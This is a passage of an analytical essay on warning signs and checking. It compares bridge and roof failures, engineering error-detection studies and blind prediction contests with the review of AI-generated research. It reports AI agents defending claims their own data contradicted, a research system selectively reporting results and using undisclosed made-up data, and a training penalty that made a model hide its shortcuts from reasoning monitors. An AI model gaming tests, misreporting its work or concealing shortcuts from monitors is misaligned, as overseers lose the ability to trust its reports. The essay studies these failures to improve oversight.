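| 24 February | A loud crack as workers removed the temporary supports, and a visible crack at the joint | Stopped briefly, inspected the span and continued |
| 10 March | More cracking after workers placed the span on its piers and slackened steel rods inside the diagonal | Took photographs |
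| 12–13 March | Cracks that the contractor considered large and worrying | FIGG replied, twice in one day, that they were not a safety issue |
| 14 March | The firm due to retighten the rods asked for an analysis of the bridge first | The contractor answered that FIGG had already ruled out a safety issue |
| 15 March | FIGG's engineer saw the cracks himself and, by the inspectors' minutes, found them more significant than in the photographs | He told a meeting that there was no safety concern, and retightening went ahead above open traffic lanes |

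Reinforced concrete often has harmless cracks up to about 0.4 millimetres wide. The cracks at this joint were more than 40 times that width, or at least 16 millimetres.

FIGG wanted to retighten the rods because the cracks had grown when workers slackened them. But the rods ran along the diagonal, at about 32 degrees to the deck. For every 100 units of tension, a rod pressed the joint down onto the deck with 53 units of force (100 × sin 32°) and pushed it outwards with 85 (100 × cos 32°). The downward force helped hold the joint in place, but the outward force was 1.6 times as large and added to the push that was already breaking the joint. FIGG's engineer didn't have the retightening independently reviewed because he regarded it as restoring an earlier condition, not changing the design. According to the NTSB, retightening couldn't restore that condition because the concrete was already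 damaged.

FIGG did tell the crew to stop and call if the cracks grew during the retightening. It expected them to stay the same or shrink. An inspector watching the cracks from the deck saw no growth, and the bridge collapsed just as the crew finished.

### Why the work went on

In both cases an observation contradicted what the analysis implied about how the structure would behave, and the designers explained the observation away. At Hartford the inspectors told the designers about the sag twice, and in Florida photographs of the cracks reached everyone who could have acted. But nobody had agreed beforehand on a sag or a crack width at which work had to stop. The Hartford designers were right that measurements never quite match calculations, but without a limit, that answer would have excused a sag of any size.

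Each party could also easily pass responsibility to another. The NTSB faults five parties in the Florida case for failing to stop the work or close the road. The inspectors recorded in their minutes of the last meeting that FIGG had given an assurance of safety, while FIGG recorded in its own minutes that nobody had expressed concern.

Two collapses can't show how reliable warning signs are. Investigators write reports on structures that fell, not on the far larger number that sagged or cracked and are still standing. The NTSB also lists harmless causes of cracks, such as shrinkage and temperature, so engineers can't stop work on a concrete bridge at every crack. The Florida case is the stronger evidence of the two because the cracks were both far too wide and growing. The Hartford case is harder to judge without knowing how many other roofs of that period sagged twice as much as predicted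 and stayed up.

### Contradictions in an agent's own results

In AI-generated research, the closest equivalent to a crack is a result that doesn't fit. Two runs of a benchmark may give different results, as with Sakana's kernels, or a general claim may fail in one row of the paper's own table. In *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Eulig (2026) looked for the second kind of contradiction in AI agents' work.

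Eulig, a physicist at Harvard, gave each agent a simulator of a light detector buried in ice. Muons and electrons give off light as they pass the detector. The agent had to run simulations at distances between 10 and 25 metres and report whether the arrival times of the light can be used to tell the two particles apart. A muon travels in a straight line, and the first of its light arrives in a sharp front. An electron sets off a compact shower of particles whose light arrives over about 10 nanoseconds. One sound measure is therefore the share of the light that arrives within a nanosecond of the first photon, which is about twice as large for muons at 10 and 20 metres. The overall spread of the arrival times, a tempting alternative, separates the particles at 20 metres but hardly at all at 10.

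In each of the study's 28 episodes, an agent carried out a complete investigation without human help after the first prompt. Twenty episodes used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and eight used two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models. The prompt had four versions, which gave the agent different amounts of information. Eulig counted an episode as a case of "correct answer, wrong mechanism" when the reported result was correct but the agent justified it with physics that its own data contradicted, or extended it to conditions that its data didn't support.

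| What the prompt contained | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| The question and a five-step procedure, with a search for possible mistakes | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| The sound measure and the physics behind it | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Two measures to compare and a partly false hint | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |
| All prompts | 4 of 20 | 3 of 8 |

One Gemini agent argued from the physics of showers that light from electrons always spreads over a longer time than light from muons. Its own numbers fit this rule at 10 metres, where the spread was 5.68 nanoseconds for electrons and 4.73 for muons. At 20 and 25 metres, the muon light had the longer spread (10.25 nanoseconds against 9.10, and 8.84 against 6.61), but the agent still claimed that the rule held at all distances.

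Another Gemini agent held the opposite rule, that muon light spreads more widely, and noticed that its data at 25 metres contradicted it. The agent attributed this to extra scattering of the light and still called the measure robust, much as the Hartford designers had attributed the sag to simplifying assumptions. This time the contradiction was a false alarm, because muons did have the wider spread at 25 metres when Eulig pooled all the runs. The single run had differed by chance, so the agent's explanation was wrong, but it could not have known that from its own data.

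A Claude agent dealt honestly with a false hint in its prompt but not with its own later result. The hint was that electrons produce more early light. All five Claude agents that received it, including this one, tested it and rejected it. This agent then chose the overall spread as its measure and claimed that geometry alone spreads muon light over 10 to 15 nanoseconds, but its own figure for muons at 10 metres was 6.73, barely above the 6.52 for electrons.

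Instructing the agents to look for mistakes had mixed results. None of the five Claude agents given this instruction defended a contradicted claim, but four of them stopped using arrival times as their main measure. Three of those four simply counted photons, which avoided the error but didn't answer the question. Both Gemini agents given the same instruction defended a claim that their own tables contradicted.

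In four of the seven failures, the report contradicted the agent's own table, and anyone who compared the two could have seen it. The other three were harder to see because the agents had measured early light as a fraction of each event's total duration, which made electrons appear to have the sharper front. Muons had the sharper front when early light was measured in nanoseconds on the same data, but none of the three agents did that calculation.

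The counts are weak evidence of how common the problem is. All the episodes concern one simulated experiment, Eulig alone classified them, and newer models have replaced the three he tested. He claims only that the failure exists, and the published data support that claim.

### When a penalty removes the sign

AI systems also produce warnings in words. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text often mentions a shortcut they are about to take, such as exploiting a flaw in a test. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, presented reading this reasoning as a promising way to catch shortcuts, which became more complex and harder to detect as training continued.

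Google has since reported a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, in a passage reproduced in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and did not feed into any production model. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

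Suppose, as a rough approximation, that the 26% is a rise in the number of shortcuts, from 100 at the start to 126 at the end. The number the model didn't mention then rises from 11 to 46, and the number it mentioned falls from 89 to 80. A supervisor who only counted suspicious words would have reported a 61% improvement while the model was taking more shortcuts and leaving about four times as many unmentioned. The model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end, so reading its reasoning remained of some use.

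Condemning one concrete beam has no effect on how the next one cracks. People can hide cracks, and the Hartford subcontractor removed a visible sign of distortion when he cut his supports to fit, but the frame stayed just as distorted and anyone could have measured it again. Training an AI model, by contrast, changes the system that produces both the shortcut and the remark about it, so a penalty meant for the shortcut can remove the remark.

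This could affect research directly. If a developer trains a research agent on reviewers' scores, and reviewers mark papers down for results that don't fit, the agent can raise its score by finding out why a result doesn't fit or, with much less work, by leaving it out. Google's run did not involve research papers, so it is an inference that agents would learn to leave such results out.

Cheating may be getting rarer. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This is much stronger evidence if the testers counted what the models did rather than what they wrote about it.

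### Whether complete logs make up for this

Defenders of AI-generated research can reply that, unlike a structure, it leaves complete logs. The Hartford engineers could measure how far the roof sagged but had no record of the force in each bar. An AI agent's developer can log every command the agent runs, every file it changes and every result it discards.

The reply is good, and both AI examples support it. Google could identify unmentioned shortcuts from recognisable features in the solutions. Eulig found the three less visible contradictions by recalculating from the agents' saved simulation data. Neither check relied on the agent being candid, and a human scientist's notebook rarely makes such checks possible.

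But the Florida bridge had good records too. The parties photographed the cracks from 13 February until the morning of the collapse, and the inspectors wrote three reports, one of which mislabelled where the cracks were. Everyone had received the evidence, yet the work continued. Logs can likewise reveal a contradiction only if someone compares them with the claim, and experiments are needed to show whether reviewers do better when they have logs.

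The log also includes the agent's written reasoning, which training can change. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has tracked the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. The institute's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring methods are new and that their limits are poorly understood. Commands and raw results are probably safer to rely on than reasoning, as long as the agent can't edit them, because the agent can't produce its result without them.

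### What a stop-work rule would have to specify

Eulig proposes a check that could act as a stop-work rule for one kind of claim:

1. Take the agent's explanation of why its result holds.
2. Turn it into a prediction about a neighbouring case that the agent did not use to support the claim, such as "at 25 metres, muon light spreads more widely".
3. Look up the data for that case, or run one more simulation.
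4. If the prediction fails, a person must examine the explanation before anyone accepts a claim based on it.

This check flags the four failures in which the agent's own table contains a contradiction. The other three need a second check, which recalculates the result with a measure already known to be sound. That is possible when somebody repeats known physics, but seldom in a real discovery. Together the checks catch all seven failures, which is unsurprising because Eulig designed them after classifying the episodes. Passing both doesn't confirm an explanation, since a wrong one can predict correctly in every case anyone tries.

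A working rule would need a prediction with a tolerance, both written down before the results come in. At Hartford there was a prediction but no tolerance. No such rule can be written for a conceptual proposal that predicts nothing measurable.

The rule would also have to state how much data a test needs before its failure counts. Suppose the rule is to run one simulation of 50 events per particle and stop if muons and electrons come out in the wrong order. In Eulig's runs, the sound measure never failed this test at 10 or 20 metres. At 25 metres, where only about four photons arrive per event, it failed in 11 of 26 runs, so the rule would have stopped correct work 42% of the time. The same rule would often miss a bad claim. The claim that muon light is always more spread out breaks down at 10 metres, but only 10 of 25 single runs there came out in the wrong order. More events per run would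 reduce both kinds of mistake but require more computing.

Choosing what to monitor matters as much as setting the limit. FIGG's instruction in Florida covered only whether the cracks grew during a few hours of work, although they were already far wider than acceptable. A rule for research could repeat this mistake by requiring only that a new run agree with the previous one, even when both disagree with the claim.

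Someone other than whoever made the prediction should decide whether work may resume. In Florida, each question about safety went back to FIGG, whose own calculations were in doubt. An explanation for a misfit should be grounds for restarting work only after a new prediction drawn from it has been tested and confirmed. For instance, the agent that blamed scattering for the reversal could have run more events at 25 metres, which would have shown that the reversal was due to chance.

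Stopping also needs a definition, since research has no equivalent of closing a road. It could mean that nobody submits the result, cites it or lets another agent build on it until the question is settled, while unrelated work continues. For a system that writes a paper every few hours, the ban on building further matters most. Pausing a result disrupts much less than halting a construction site, so research could set a stricter limit than builders can, provided that false alarms don't use up the time of the people who check them.

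Finally, the rule has to keep training from suppressing warning signs. A separate program could compare each claim with the raw results, and the developer could leave the agent's own remarks about anomalies out of its score, so that reporting one is not directly penalized. But if the developer trains the next agent only on papers that passed the comparison, that agent will do better by avoiding any test that might produce a contradiction.

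## Experiments on reviewers: how many errors they find

A contradiction between a claim and its evidence is useful only if a reviewer notices it. Experiments with planted errors can measure checking efficiency, the share of errors that reviewers find. Nobody can calculate this share for ordinary work, because nobody knows how many errors it contains.

### Planted errors in structural calculations

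In the 1980s, Mark Stewart and Robert Melchers, two researchers in Australia, ran experiments on how well reviewers find errors in structural design. For one survey, they planted several errors in wind load calculations for a low-rise frame and asked practising structural engineers to check the calculations. They looked at how the engineers' success varied with the size of each error, the size of its effect on the design, and the time spent checking.

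A large error can have a small effect, and a small error a large one. Doubling the wind pressure on one small panel is a 100% error that may hardly change the frame, while a 10% error in the pressure on the whole building looks less odd but affects every member. Earlier writers had suggested formulas for how checking depends on error size and time, but Stewart and Melchers concluded from the survey that these were too simple.

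Stewart and Melchers (1989), in *Checking Models in Structural Design*, went on to study three kinds of checking separately:

- Self-checking, where designers go over their own work. The data came from engineering undergraduates' reassessed exam answers.
- Independent detailed checking, where a second engineer goes through the calculations. The data came from a survey of practising engineers.
- Overview checking, where an experienced engineer judges whether the results look right without redoing them. These data also came from practising engineers.

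*Checking Models in Structural Design* proposes a mathematical model for each kind of checking, covering the effects of error size, time and experience. It describes its data as limited and its results as preliminary. The self-checking data are the weakest of the three because students taking an exam are poor substitutes for designers, who have drawings, colleagues and more time. The surveys are more useful as a method than as a source of a single efficiency figure for "an engineer's check", since efficiency can vary with the error, the checker and the hours available.

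### Simulated designers

Researchers can't let buildings collapse to test which checks would have prevented it, so Stewart and Melchers also used simulation. They modelled the design of a rafter for a steel portal-frame building, with human errors at known rates and typical checks. Checking efficiencies between 0.6 and 0.9 increased reliability the most, and two separate checks were often enough to virtually eliminate failures from human error. These figures describe how good a check needs to be, but they don't show that any real engineer's check was that good. The result for two checks also depends on how often both checkers miss the same errors.

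A later decision model for the same sort of rafter included the cost of checking. According to *Optimization of structural design checking*, the best policy is thorough self-checking plus an overview check. One independent check is also worthwhile if a failure would be catastrophic.

Stewart (1992), in *Simulation of Human Error in Reinforced Concrete Design*, looked more closely at the errors designers can catch by noticing that a result is unreasonable. His simulated designer designs a concrete beam in eleven steps, including looking up values in tables and a chart, doing four calculations, and choosing steel bars. The error rates came from surveys and earlier studies. For example, undergraduates got about 1.3% of single additions or multiplications wrong, and professional engineers misread a design chart 2% of the time. Whenever a result falls outside reasonable limits, the simulated designer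 repeats earlier steps.

| Task | Errors per design before correction | After correction | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four table look-ups | 0.050 | 0.035 | 30% |
| One chart reading | 0.018 | 0.002 | 88% |
| Four calculations | 0.205 | 0.027 | 87% |
| Choosing the bars | 0.012 | 0.012 | 1% |
| Whole design | 0.285 | 0.076 | 73% |

A slip in a calculation can make the answer wrong by a factor of ten, and the designer notices. Someone who misreads a table usually takes the value next to the right one, which looks plausible, so most of these errors go unnoticed. Designers choose the reinforcing bars after the last check for reasonableness, so no later check catches a mistake in that choice.

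The overall 73% is probably too high. Stewart's simulated designer rejects any beam depth more than 50% away from the correct one, but a real designer doesn't know the correct depth. Stewart also assumed that leaving out any step would halt the design, so the simulation contains no errors of omission.

### How engineers say they find errors

Interviews describe more fully what checkers do, but they can't measure their efficiency. For *How Structural Engineers Find Errors in Analysis and Design Results*, Hanson (2021) interviewed 35 structural engineers and collected 145 pieces of information about errors. He sorted their strategies into eight categories, the last of which is "other". The table applies the first seven to the floor beam and to a research paper, using illustrative examples that are not Hanson's.

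| Strategy | On the floor beam | On a research paper |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Compare the program's bending moment with *wL*²/8 | Compare the result with an earlier study or a second analysis |
| Rule of thumb | Compare the beam's depth with the usual depth for its span | Ask whether effects in this field are normally so large |
| Information check | Confirm the span and load against the drawings | Confirm the sample size and settings against the original files |
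| Visualization | Plot the bent shape and see whether the ends rotate | Plot the raw data instead of reading the average |
| Extreme value | Set the load to zero and see whether the moment vanishes | Shuffle the labels and see whether the score falls to chance |
| Previous experience | Recall a similar beam that gave trouble | Recall a similar study whose test data leaked |
| Field | Look at the beam on site | Run the experiment again |

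Most of these checks need something besides the finished document, such as the drawings or the model. A reviewer who has only the PDF of a research paper can use rules of thumb and experience, and can compare the result with other publications, but the information check, the plot of raw data and the extreme-value test all need data or code.

Hanson concluded that training should rely heavily on comparison, and that the engineers who create a design should share responsibility for its quality with the reviewers. STRUCTURE magazine's *Quick Methods for Finding Errors* (2006), based on an earlier set of interviews, puts more emphasis on the reviewers. It describes 39 instances in which one engineer found a mistake in another's work, and presents them as clear evidence for having someone else check the work. The article also notes that the engineers interviewed were mostly senior and spend more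 of their time reviewing, and that people may prefer not to talk about their own mistakes.

Of 87 problems in those interviews, 14 came to light only in the field. Office checks could catch a much smaller share of errors than the 84% these figures suggest, because nobody can recall an error that was never found, and most structures are strong enough that an error can go unnoticed.

Tawresey (2007) remarks in *Measure Twice, Cut Once* that one group of checkers, using a checklist, found as many additional errors as they had found the first time. Their first pass therefore found at most about half of the errors.

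### People who review research papers

Reviewers of research papers seem to do worse. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarizes controlled trials in which experimenters inserted errors or weaknesses into a manuscript. Human reviewers found a quarter to a third of these flaws, and training helped little. Reviewers of the same manuscript also agree only weakly.

An efficiency of 0.25 to 0.33 is about half the lower end of the range that worked best in the portal-frame simulation. This is a reason not to treat one round of peer review as a detailed independent check, although the two figures come from different tasks and so don't prove that engineers check better than scientists do. Few reviewers redo an analysis. Their work is closer to overview checking, and they often know the subject less well than the author does.

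### AI reviewers

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers in the same way in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, using 15 recent preprints in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. A language model planted 357 errors in them, of four types and three levels of severity. Among numerical errors, a subtle one was a figure that differed in the second decimal place between the abstract and the body, and a blatant one was a set of percentages that added up to more than 100. The team also used a clean copy of each paper to count false alarms.

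Twelve AI reviewers read every version they could handle. One of them, the team's own Skepthical, retrieves cited papers, checks algebra with mathematical software and runs code to test numbers. The team froze Skepthical the day before the astrophysics papers appeared, so nobody could have tuned it to them. The table shows what share of the errors in astrophysics some of the reviewers found.

| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
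|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 47% | 80% | 74% | 82% | 71% |
| GPT-5.5, long instructions | 18% | 80% | 76% | 73% | 61% |
| Claude Code, long instructions | 27% | 91% | 71% | 56% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long instructions | 11% | 58% | 45% | 36% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence request | 4% | 13% | 2% | 27% | 12% |

The long instructions had 978 lines and worked much like Tawresey's checklist. They tripled the number of errors Gemini 3.1 Pro found and raised Claude Opus 4.7's share from 37% to 53% of errors, but GPT-5.5 rose only from 60.5% to 61.3%. Claude Code, an agent that can run programs, did best at checking numbers because it wrote small scripts to test them. Learning to imitate thousands of real reviews evidently did not teach two small open models to find errors, since they caught at most 3%, even in machine learning, the field the reviews came from.

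Citation errors were the hardest type to find in astrophysics, since a reviewer must know what the cited paper says. Skepthical had a large lead there because it fetches the papers. In machine learning, it found 53% of citation errors, while three systems that were not required to retrieve papers found 58% to 60%. Zubeldia and colleagues suggest that the models' training already covered that literature better. GPT-5.5 with long instructions also had the highest total in machine learning, 81%. Most systems had false-positive rates below 10%, and most of the false alarms came from remarks about mathematics.

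Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71, and the worst, a commercial review tool, caught 30. All the systems together caught 93. How much a second reviewer adds depends on how many of the same errors both reviewers miss. Litvak cites a similar experiment by Chenhao Tan's group at the University of Chicago, across eight subject areas, in which the best setup found 71.6% of the errors.

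All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers reported every measure, manipulation and exclusion. Litvak had also deleted the details of preregistration, the public record of a plan made before collecting data. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published the one that worked. A careful reviewer would have asked about the missing information.

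A high catch rate can also come with a lot of comments to check. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 51 per paper, and caught about seven planted errors in each. The other comments may include real faults in the original papers, trivial points and false alarms, but Litvak didn't measure how many were false. If an expert needs five minutes to judge each comment, checking the comments on one paper takes more than four hours, compared with a model fee of 30 cents.

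### How far planted errors resemble real ones

The models' catch rate of 71% is much higher than the human rate of a quarter to a third, but the two aren't directly comparable because the errors were different. The models found practically all the errors in Litvak's first set, so he made the errors harder to find, largely by deleting text. The 71% depends partly on when he stopped making them harder. A fair comparison would test people and AI systems on the same papers.

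The mix of error types matters just as much. Zubeldia and colleagues planted equal numbers of the four types, but there is no reason to expect equal numbers in real papers. Suppose that 70% of the errors in a batch of astrophysics papers are citation errors and the other three types make up 10% each. At the rates in the table, Claude Code would find about 40% of all the errors. If 70% were wrong numbers instead, it would find 79%. Nobody knows how common each type of error is in published work, and Litvak considers this his study's most important limitation. He suggests estimating these frequencies from the errors reviewers find, corrected for how often they miss each type. That doesn't work for any kind of error that every reviewer misses, because the count to be corrected is zero.

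Samples of this size can't rank reviewers precisely either. With 100 errors, chance can move a score of 71 by about nine points either way. Zubeldia's totals are uncertain by about six points for the best systems, but scores for a single type of error are often uncertain by 10 to 15 points. Litvak spot-checked his planted errors and the scoring instead of checking every case by hand. In both studies a language model helped make the errors, so they may be easy for other language models to recognise. Newer models have come out since, so the exact scores are already dated. The difficulty of spotting omissions will probably last longer, because nothing on the page prompts the reader to look for them.

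Other studies examine reviews of real papers, which avoids artificial errors but leaves no list of known errors to score the reviews against. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Several praised the AI reviewers for reading the code and finding where it differed from the text. One thought the human reviewers were very good and the AI was better only at checking the code. That is a real advantage if few human reviewers open the code.

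### The paper alone, or the logs as well

A paper written by an AI agent may not reveal faults in how the agent ran the study. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source systems that run whole studies, Agent Laboratory and the AI Scientist v2. They invented a task that could not have been in either system's training data, in which strings of coloured shapes are accepted or rejected according to a hidden rule. They looked for four faults: choosing easy benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, misusing metrics, and reporting selectively.

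Their test for selective reporting is the clearest. A researcher should choose between methods without looking at the test data, or the final score will be too high. Luo and colleagues gave each system five versions of a study, ranked by performance on the training and tuning data. When the test scores agreed with that ranking, the AI Scientist v2 never chose the bottom version. When the researchers reversed only the test scores, it chose the bottom version 49% of the time. A reader of the finished paper would see one good test score and wouldn't know about the other four.

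The team also found shortcuts it hadn't been looking for. Both systems sometimes ran their experiments on a fraction of the data, or on data they had made up, without disclosing it in the paper. In some of these runs, the AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy on a test whose wrong labels should have limited it to 80% or 70%. A reader who knew about the wrong labels could have caught this with a rough estimate.

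Luo and colleagues tested what an auditor can detect. For each fault, they assembled 200 cases, half of which contained it. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged each case twice, once from the paper alone and once from the paper, logs and code.

| Fault | Found, paper alone | False alarms | Found, with logs and code | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
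| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misused metrics | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selective reporting | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

The auditor did about as well as guessing when it had only the paper. It flagged 47% of the faulty studies and 44% of the sound ones, and its overall accuracy was 51%. Its accuracy rose to 74% when it also had the logs and code. This is direct evidence for defending AI-generated research on the grounds that its logs are complete, at least when the auditor is a machine. The experiment didn't test the logs and code separately, so we can't tell which helped more.

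Even the better auditor would be awkward to use. Half of the cases in the experiment were faulty. Suppose instead that 100 studies out of 1,000 have one of these faults:

1. The auditor finds 78 of the 100 faulty studies.
2. It also flags 30% of the 900 sound ones, which is 270.
3. Of the 348 flagged studies, only 78 are faulty, or 22%.

Someone would have to recheck about 4.5 flagged studies to find each faulty one, and 22 faulty studies would pass. An editor could use such an auditor to decide which papers to read closely, but not to reject any.

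The test was in some ways easier than real reviewing. The auditor's instructions named the fault and gave rules for detecting it, whereas a reviewer has to think of the fault first. When the two systems had seldom or never committed a fault, as with data leakage, the team inserted it by hand and altered the logs to match. Those logs may be clearer than logs from a real failure. But Gemini 2.5 Flash was a small, fast model even in 2025, and a current model would probably do better with the same files.

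### Judging whether the research is worth doing

A study can be pointless even if every step is correct. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can judge which proposals for AI safety research are worthwhile. A model is given two proposals and must predict which one an experienced researcher preferred. The best model tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs. The team estimates that another researcher would agree on 77%.

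Guessing on 92 pairs gives a score between about 40% and 60% nineteen times out of twenty, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from chance. The pairs also reuse the same 50 proposals, which increases the uncertainty. The other models all scored within that 40% to 60% range, the lowest at about 41%.

Each proposal answered a question, such as how to find attacks that existing tests miss. Some of the models' failures came from dwelling on how well a proposal answered its question, which the instructions had asked the judges not to do. When the team removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points, though on only 18 pairs. Swapping the order of two proposals could also shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 points.

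Ten researchers scored the proposals and initially agreed with one another 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Baig and colleagues then had them discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. After that, agreement rose to 68% among judgments that a researcher held with strong confidence. The team kept only pairs of proposals that a researcher with strong confidence had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. The 77% therefore applies to the clearest cases, and on an ordinary pair of proposals there may be no expert verdict for a model to match.

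Better checking would remove only some of the disagreement. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know of relevant earlier work. But 23% came from different expectations about how AI systems behave, and 21% from different views of what makes research valuable. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers in *TASTE* had only about ten minutes per proposal, which matches the schedule of 90 minutes of reading and 60 of discussion for 15 proposals. More time would presumably reduce the misreadings more than the other disagreements.

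In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) address a narrower question with far more data. They reconstructed 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference and asked models whether each method was sound. The correct answers come from the conference reviewers' soundness scores. These are also opinions, and reviewers of this kind agree only weakly about the same manuscript.

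### What an engineer's checker has to decide

Answers in the wind-load survey could be counted as errors because the calculation had correct values. An engineer who checks a real design has a wider task, but it still has limits. On the Institution of Structural Engineers' (IStructE) *Calculation model design and check certificate*, the checker confirms that the data are accurate, complete and appropriate, that the methods are suitable and correctly applied, and that the results are consistent with the inputs and with expectations.

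A research reviewer could sign nearly the same words, but judging whether a method is "suitable" would be much harder. For the floor beam, a code and a textbook formula settle the question. For the AI agent whose training method raised a test score from 78% to 84%, a reviewer can confirm both scores but must still decide, with no code to consult, whether the agent put as much effort into tuning the old method as the new one, whether the test measures the ability that the paper claims to improve, and whether the result matters. Zubeldia and colleagues left significance and novelty out of their benchmark because these are harder to quantify than a wrong sign. An AI reviewer that finds 80% of the planted errors has shown it can do the part of a review that most resembles an engineer's check.

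The contrast is weaker for omissions, since engineers, like anyone, can overlook what isn't in front of them. But when the reviewer of the Florida bridge left out the joints and the stages of construction, the omissions were easy to identify because engineers agreed on what a complete check includes. Checklists set a similar standard for some kinds of research, such as clinical trials and psychology experiments, but a new kind of study has no such list.

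A reviewer who suspects a gap can ask the author about it. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, argues that peer review has always relied on this, since human authors must answer questions and stand to lose their reputation if they mislead. An AI agent has no career to lose, and its explanation may not reflect how it reached the result. Mo would replace the author's accountability with automatic records of the work. Luo's auditor had such records and still missed a third of the cases of selective reporting, where discarded results are left out of the paper.

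## Blind predictions: whether independent analyses make separate mistakes

A reviewer who reads an analysis starts from its assumptions, whereas a team that builds an independent model has to choose its own. The second model exposes an error in the first only if the second team didn't make the same one. Engineers can measure how often teams make the same error by having many teams predict the strength of the same specimen before a laboratory breaks it.

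### Contests to predict a failure load

In a blind prediction contest, the organisers build a full-size specimen, publish its drawings and some material data, and collect predictions of the load at which it will fail. Then they load it until it fails. Entrants can't adjust their models to match the result because they don't know it yet. Cervenka, Cervenka and colleagues see a risk of such adjustment whenever analysts test software against published experiments (*Uncertainty in the Simulation of Concrete Fracture and Comparison with Blind Competitions*).

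The University of California, Berkeley, held a contest of this kind in 2021, using a concrete beam 3.56 metres deep and 21 metres long but only 25 centimetres thick, like a slice of a very thick foundation slab. Only one half of the beam contained stirrups, which resist shear. The half without them failed first. The laboratory then strapped that half with steel bars and loaded the beam again until the other half failed, so one beam gave two results. *What We Can and Cannot Learn from a Single Shear Test* (Xu, Dönmez and colleagues, 2023) reports that there were 59 entrants and that the winner's prediction was 2.7% too high for the half without stirrups and 9.8% too low for the half with them. He used a spreadsheet and a program that analyses one cross-section at a time, which is closer to a hand calculation than to a finite element model of the whole beam.

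Six years earlier, the University of Toronto broke a similar strip, 4 metres deep and 20 metres long, in a test that also exposed a weakness in the American design code. The University of Toronto's *Shear brilliance* reports that the organisers invited predictions from about 350 research groups and engineers and received close to 100 responses. Evan Bentz, one of the professors in charge, blamed the wide variation in the predictions on a lack of knowledge and inconsistent building codes.

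*Treatment of modelling uncertainty of NLFEA in fib Model Code 2020*, by Engen, Hendriks and colleagues, collects 17 cases from contests on concrete structures, six of which are in the table. The typical prediction is the geometric mean, calculated from the paper's logarithmic averages, and the spread is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

| Specimen | Predictions | Typical prediction against measured strength | Spread |
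|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto strip, no stirrups | 66 | 44% too high | 60% |
| Toronto strip, with stirrups | 43 | 10% too low | 35% |
| Concrete panel B | 27 | 11% too low | 44% |
| Concrete panel D | 27 | 27% too high | 46% |
| Slab strip D2 | 8 | 11% too low | 5% |
| Slender columns | 8 | 13% too high | 8% |

The typical prediction was too high in nine of the 17 cases and too low in eight, but within a single case the errors were often in the same direction. The eight predictions for slab strip D2 agreed closely, and nearly all were too low. The eight for the slender columns also agreed fairly well, but they overestimated the strength, which is the dangerous direction. Strauss, Mandić Ivanković and colleagues (2020), in *Round-Robin Modelling of the Load-bearing Capacity of Slender Columns*, likewise found that detailed computer models sometimes clearly overestimated the strength of such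 columns, while the simpler methods in the design code were too cautious.

A contest at Delft tested whether common rules would bring predictions closer together. The scatter at a workshop in 2007 had been too large, so Dutch and Italian researchers wrote a guideline on how to set up finite element models of concrete, and the organisers asked 14 teams to follow it when predicting the strength of a bridge girder. In *Organizing an international blind prediction contest for improving a guideline*, de Boer, Hendriks and colleagues (2018) report predictions from 29% below the measured load to 11% above it. The predictions averaged 96% of the measured load, with a standard deviation of 13%. Averaging worked well because some predictions were too high and others too low. But the organisers found that the guideline led to models that underestimated how much the concrete between cracks stiffens a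 girder, so common rules can give every team the same fault even when they reduce scatter.

One team's record shows how much a prediction depends on individual decisions. Cervenka and colleagues entered five contests with the same software and predicted eight failure loads, with errors from −25% to +69%. Five predictions were too high and three too low. At Toronto they were within 9% on both halves of the strip. At Berkeley they were 25% and 22% too low, mainly because they had allowed for the concrete shrinking as it dried. With the software's default settings, which ignored shrinkage, they would have been only 12% off on the half without stirrups. The 69% error came from a later Delft contest, where they had assumed a perfect bond between a precast beam and the concrete poured on top of it. Comparison with an independent model is a good way to expose choices like these, since another team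 could easily have decided differently.

### Within-model and between-model uncertainty

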